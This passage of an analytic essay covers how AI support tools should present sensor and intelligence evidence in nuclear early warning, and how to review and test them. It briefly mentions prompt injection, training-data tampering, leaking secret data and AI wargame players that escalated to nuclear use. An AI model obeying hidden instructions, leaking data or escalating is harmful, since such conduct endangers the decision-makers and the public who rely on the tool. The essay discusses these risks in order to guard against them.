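A sensor alarm can also bias how intelligence is read. A language model that knows about the alarm may interpret ambiguous reports as more threatening, and its summary will then look like support for the alarm. Warning centres could avoid this by keeping a standing assessment of the adversary, written before any alarm, and listing later reports beside it. In a fast crisis the assessment might be hours out of date, so officers would have to read the later reports themselves.

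### What a confidence score can mean

Separate reporting also lets engineers test the sensor part. A year contains 52,560 ten-minute periods. If a system's false-alarm probability is 1 in 10,000 per period, its operators should see about five false alarms a year, enough for a rough check. After a year with none, engineers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability is below about 3 ÷ 52,560, or 1 in 17,500. Supporting a claim of 1 in a million would take 57 years without a false alarm.

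The absence of real attacks has a fairly small effect on this part of the score. If the system would detect 90 per cent of attacks instead of 99 per cent, the ratio falls only from 9,900 to 9,000. The lower detection rate would matter a great deal if the system missed an attack, but it would hardly change how strongly an alarm indicates one.

Engineers can measure a warning system's false-alarm rate, but nobody can test the rest of the score. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a system on, and think this pushes designers towards language models, whose advice under pressure many experts doubt. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that a system trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. The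 false-alarm rate itself, if measured over years of quiet operation, may not hold when an adversary is jamming radars and flying more missiles. A display that reads "91 per cent" combines a measured number with one that somebody chose, as RYAN's computer model did when it put Soviet strength at 45. For intent, a short list of competing explanations would be less misleading than a percentage.

### Forged evidence of intent

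An adversary could corrupt a tool's assessment of intent in several ways. Su and colleagues report concern that tampering with training data could skew a system's outputs and that the system's opacity could hide the cause. The Federation of American Scientists memo adds the risk of prompt injection, in which a document the model reads contains hidden instructions.

A forger can mislead a support tool without touching its software. Shanahan gives the example of a faked video of a leader, and even a small chance of such a forgery can make a large difference. Suppose analysts would obtain a genuine video of an adversary's leader ordering preparations for war before half of all attacks, but only once in 2,000 times otherwise. The video's likelihood ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.0005 = 1,000. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a forged video turns up whether or not an attack is coming, the ratio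 falls to about 0.505 ÷ 0.0105, or 48. After the satellite alarm, the probability of an attack is then about 32 per cent, but a tool that assumed the video was genuine would report 91 per cent.

The forger could be a third country that wanted a war, or an attacker who planted reassuring material to make the other side discount its own sensors. A heat plume visible from orbit is much harder to fake than a video. Merging the two into one score would let the forger influence evidence he could not have forged directly.

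### What the screen should show

Each sensor should have its own line on the display, with three possible states: detected, not detected, and not yet able to detect. The ground radars were not yet able to detect missiles during the first minutes of Petrov's alarm, so a screen that reported "no radar detection" would have given unjustified reassurance.

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, recommends that decision-makers always be able to check AI against independent sources, that designers consider several algorithms with different training data, and that the warning system still work if the AI fails. These recommendations are sensible, but two algorithms that read the same satellite don't provide independent evidence. In 1983, both might have mistaken the same sunlit clouds for missile launches. Disagreement between them would be a useful warning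 that one had learned something wrong, but agreement would be little evidence of a real launch. Showing staff every small mismatch would also teach them to ignore mismatches.

Exercise data and notified launches need labels that stay with them on every display. In Hawaii, the officer had to catch a spoken word at the start of a recording to know it was an exercise. In November 1979, a permanent mark on every simulated missile would have appeared on every screen the simulation reached. For a notified launch, the display could draw the announced path beside the measured one, so that officers could see whether the rocket left its announced path. The label should never remove a track from the screen, because someone might mark a real track as an exercise by mistake, or an attacker might announce a research launch as cover.

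Tracing each claim to its source is most useful if the software also shows how many original sources there are, because thirty reports may all rest on one intercepted message. An officer with three minutes cannot open thirty reports but can see that they share a single source. Language models can invent a reference as easily as a fact, so a simpler program should check that each cited report exists and contains the words attributed to it.

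Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support options for nuclear use. He also warns that work done for other purposes may feed into nuclear planning without attribution, so a declaration by the last author in the chain would miss much of the AI use. The disclosure would have to stay attached to the text from the first summary onwards. Once most documents have passed through generative AI, a label that says only "AI was used" will mean very little. The West Point cadets were willing to trust a label that carried no information, which suggests that a vague one could mislead. A more useful label would record whether a model had translated, shortened or interpreted the material. A commander could then ask for the originals behind an interpretation but accept a translation without them.

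Who controls the schedule partly determines how the time that software saves is spent. Higgins argues that AI should create more time for decisions, not hurry them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 60 specialists, reports a similar point from one panellist, that delay can itself calm a crisis by leaving room for diplomacy. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy favours speed instead. On Blair's timetable, faster analysis of satellite data cannot bring the radar evidence forward, because the missiles do not rise into view until about minute ten. Briefing the president earlier would therefore only widen the gap between the briefing and the radar check. The staff could instead keep the briefing at its current time and use the saved minutes to phone the satellite ground stations. The president's advisers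 might reasonably object that he has the harder decision and needs the minutes more.

### A tool that reads what its user may not

The officers of 1983 might have gained most from a program that could search across compartments. Perroots did not know that Soviet air forces in Poland had orders similar to those in East Germany, or that RYAN existed. Hays quotes General Cotton telling senators in 2025 that STRATCOM needs "advanced platforms across multiple classifications". This could mean a separate program for each classification level or one program that can search several levels.

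If such a program drew on everything but hid its sources, its user could not trace or challenge its conclusion, or tell whether it rested on a report he had already seen in another form. Double counting would therefore be almost impossible to catch. A program that used only what the user was cleared to read would be safer, but it would not have helped Perroots.

As a middle course, the program could tell the user that relevant material exists and whom to call, and a person would decide whether to release it. Each secret report could also carry a random reference number. Two officers who were not allowed to discuss their reports could then compare numbers and find that they were relying on the same report. Security officers will object that the existence of a source can be as sensitive as its contents, and that patterns in the numbers might reveal it. A program with access to every compartment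 would be a very attractive target for the attacks the Federation of American Scientists memo describes, such as making a model leak secret data. Calling someone also takes time, so this approach suits strategic warning over days or weeks better than the minutes after a launch.

### Who should receive what

These arguments lead to a different answer for each role.

| Role | Should receive | Main objection |
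|---|---|---|
| Sensor analyst | The sensor's condition, test schedules and notified launches, but no assessment of the adversary's plans | Analysts follow the news and will have expectations anyway |
| Warning centre | Each sensor's report separately, dated intelligence with its origin, and its own side's exercises and alert changes | Three minutes is very little time to weigh so much |
| Threat assessment conference | The sensor evidence and the strategic context as two judgements, with any conflict between sources | A divided report may sound like indecision |
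| Leader | The same two judgements, the time when more evidence is due, and the option not to launch | A leader may seize on the more alarming judgement |
| Launch crew | In advance, an account of how others check an order, the alert level it requires, and a way to query a mismatch; no reasons with the order itself | A query could delay a genuine launch |
| AI tool | Physical context for a classifier; marked and separate inputs for a fusion system; intelligence and its own side's activity for a language model | Every restriction discards something that might have helped |

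The objection about sensor analysts is true but not decisive. The news gives an analyst a vague expectation, which the warning centre can still correct for, whereas a secret warning may make the analyst feel sure.

Telling the leader when the next evidence will arrive may be the easiest change in the table to make. In Blair's reconstruction, the radars detect the missiles after the briefing has begun but before the decision is due. A president who knows that a physically independent check is a few minutes away has a reason to wait that he might not otherwise think of.

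Launch crews need the least information, for the reasons seen in Hering's case. The table gives them the general account of the checks above them that Hering asked for, along with the two things Captain Bassett had in Bordne's account, a rule about alert levels and a telephone. An enemy could exploit that rule by jamming the telephones, so the crew's instructions would have to cover a call that nobody answered.

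### Exploring escalation before a crisis

Some strategists want AI to anticipate what an adversary will do, so they think it should be given far more information about intent than this. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, imagines a model with profiles of Chinese leaders, their likely objectives, their stakes in a war and the forces on each side. If planners asked how China would respond to the destruction of a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons, the model might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the answer as one input among several, and humans would still make the decision.

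The figures, which are invented, together imply a 12 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation. A planner might accept a risk of 1 per cent and refuse one of 12, but there is no record of similar strikes to show which is nearer the truth. Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary better than humans can, it is irresponsible not to use it. That is persuasive if AI can do this, but nobody yet has a way to find out. But human planners lack the same evidence and usually leave their guesses unstated, so a written estimate of 12 per cent would at least give their colleagues something to dispute.

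Leo Keay's essay for RUSI contains a more careful version, meant for exploration rather than prediction. He gives a language model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, has it explicitly weigh escalation against restraint, and runs each scenario hundreds of times. In his simulations, which include a war over Taiwan in 2030, nuclear first use tends to come when a side faces defeat in the region but before its survival is at stake. The strikes are usually limited, and most wars end in stalemate or bargaining. Exercises with human players had similar results, but the model had already been given lessons from war games, so the agreement may partly be the same evidence counted twice.

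The set-up of a game can also produce the result. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, in War on the Rocks, describes three tests that a team of wargame designers ran with AI players in a border dispute between nuclear powers. The players avoided war in the first test, and again in the second, when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons in the third, after the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The designers ran each version only a few times and say they cannot explain why their results differ from Payne's, since their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. If objectives do matter this much, the percentages in Peters's example would largely reflect what the planners told the model about Beijing's aims. Panda and Reddie deny that such games reveal how humans behave, but still see productive uses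 for language models around wargaming.

The best use of an AI support tool may be to suggest, months in advance, explanations that planners have overlooked. A NATO planner in the summer of 1983 could have asked a model how the coming exercise would look from Moscow. If the answer had been that a staged climb through the alert levels would resemble preparations for war, he could have asked intelligence officers what Soviet listeners expected and then changed the script, without needing a probability.

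### Reviews and tests

Pledges to keep humans in control leave open whether an AI tool is fit to inform those humans. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for filling that gap with fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Reviewers could previously assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. The organisation thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. It adds that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

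The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a standard risk assessment for each use of AI in nuclear command. STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that maintains the warheads would write it. The assessment would measure how often a model confabulates on realistic and probably secret data. It would also test the software with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and have specialists attack it with known methods (red-teaming). The Pentagon's chief AI office and STRATCOM would carry out the assessments. The AI office and DARPA would also gain seats or a subcommittee role on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the arsenal between the defence and energy departments.

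This is a proposal by a fellow on a policy training programme, not an adopted rule. It sets no pass mark, so an assessor could record a hazard and approve the tool anyway. It also gives STRATCOM, which wants to use AI to speed up decisions, a share in judging whether the AI is safe. STRATCOM knows the operations best, so outsiders would struggle to design a realistic test without it. An independent fail-safe review could then examine STRATCOM's assessments.

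Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable wanted evaluators to test people and software together, because models can be very good at one task and unexpectedly poor at the next. The policy options drawn up afterwards include "firebreaks", which would require a new review before a tool approved for one job could be used for a riskier one. A summariser that had begun to estimate intent, for example, would need fresh approval. In an essay for the same event, Ankit Panda suggested widening the programme that screens people for nuclear duty, citing cases in which using AI had changed people's behaviour.

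Past false alarms could supply some of the tests.

| Case | What testers would feed in | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A mass attack on the processed display, with nothing from the satellites or radars | The tool shows the conflict, sensor by sensor |
| June 1980 | Different missile counts at each command post | It points to the message lines and directs staff to the raw sensor data |
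| September 1983 | Five launches seen by one satellite at an awkward sun angle | It treats them as one piece of evidence and marks the radars as not yet able to detect |
| November 1983 | The Soviet air alert and NATO's exercise schedule | It lists fear of an attack among the explanations |
| January 1995 | One rocket off Norway, with and without the notice | It compares the rocket's path with the announced one |

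A tool that always answered "false alarm" would do well on most replays of past alarms, because none of them involved a real attack. Testers would also need a version of each case in which the attack is real, including one with only five missiles. They would have to change the names, dates and details, since a language model was probably trained on accounts of Petrov and might recall the outcome instead of weighing the evidence. Replays are more informative for rule-based software because, as Messmer explains, it follows the same rules every time, whereas a neural network's decision may not be repeatable. Even so, it is much easier to show that a tool is bad with a handful of cases than to certify that it is good.

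The same cases could test for double counting. Evaluators would give two groups of officers the same intelligence warning in their briefings, but only the second group would also receive it through the tool's score. If the second group rated an attack as more likely, they would be counting the warning twice, and the display would need changing before anyone relied on it.

New test cases would come from incident reporting, which the Federation of American Scientists includes among its policy options. NORAD kept no such records of its smaller errors before June 1980, so those errors cannot be used as tests.
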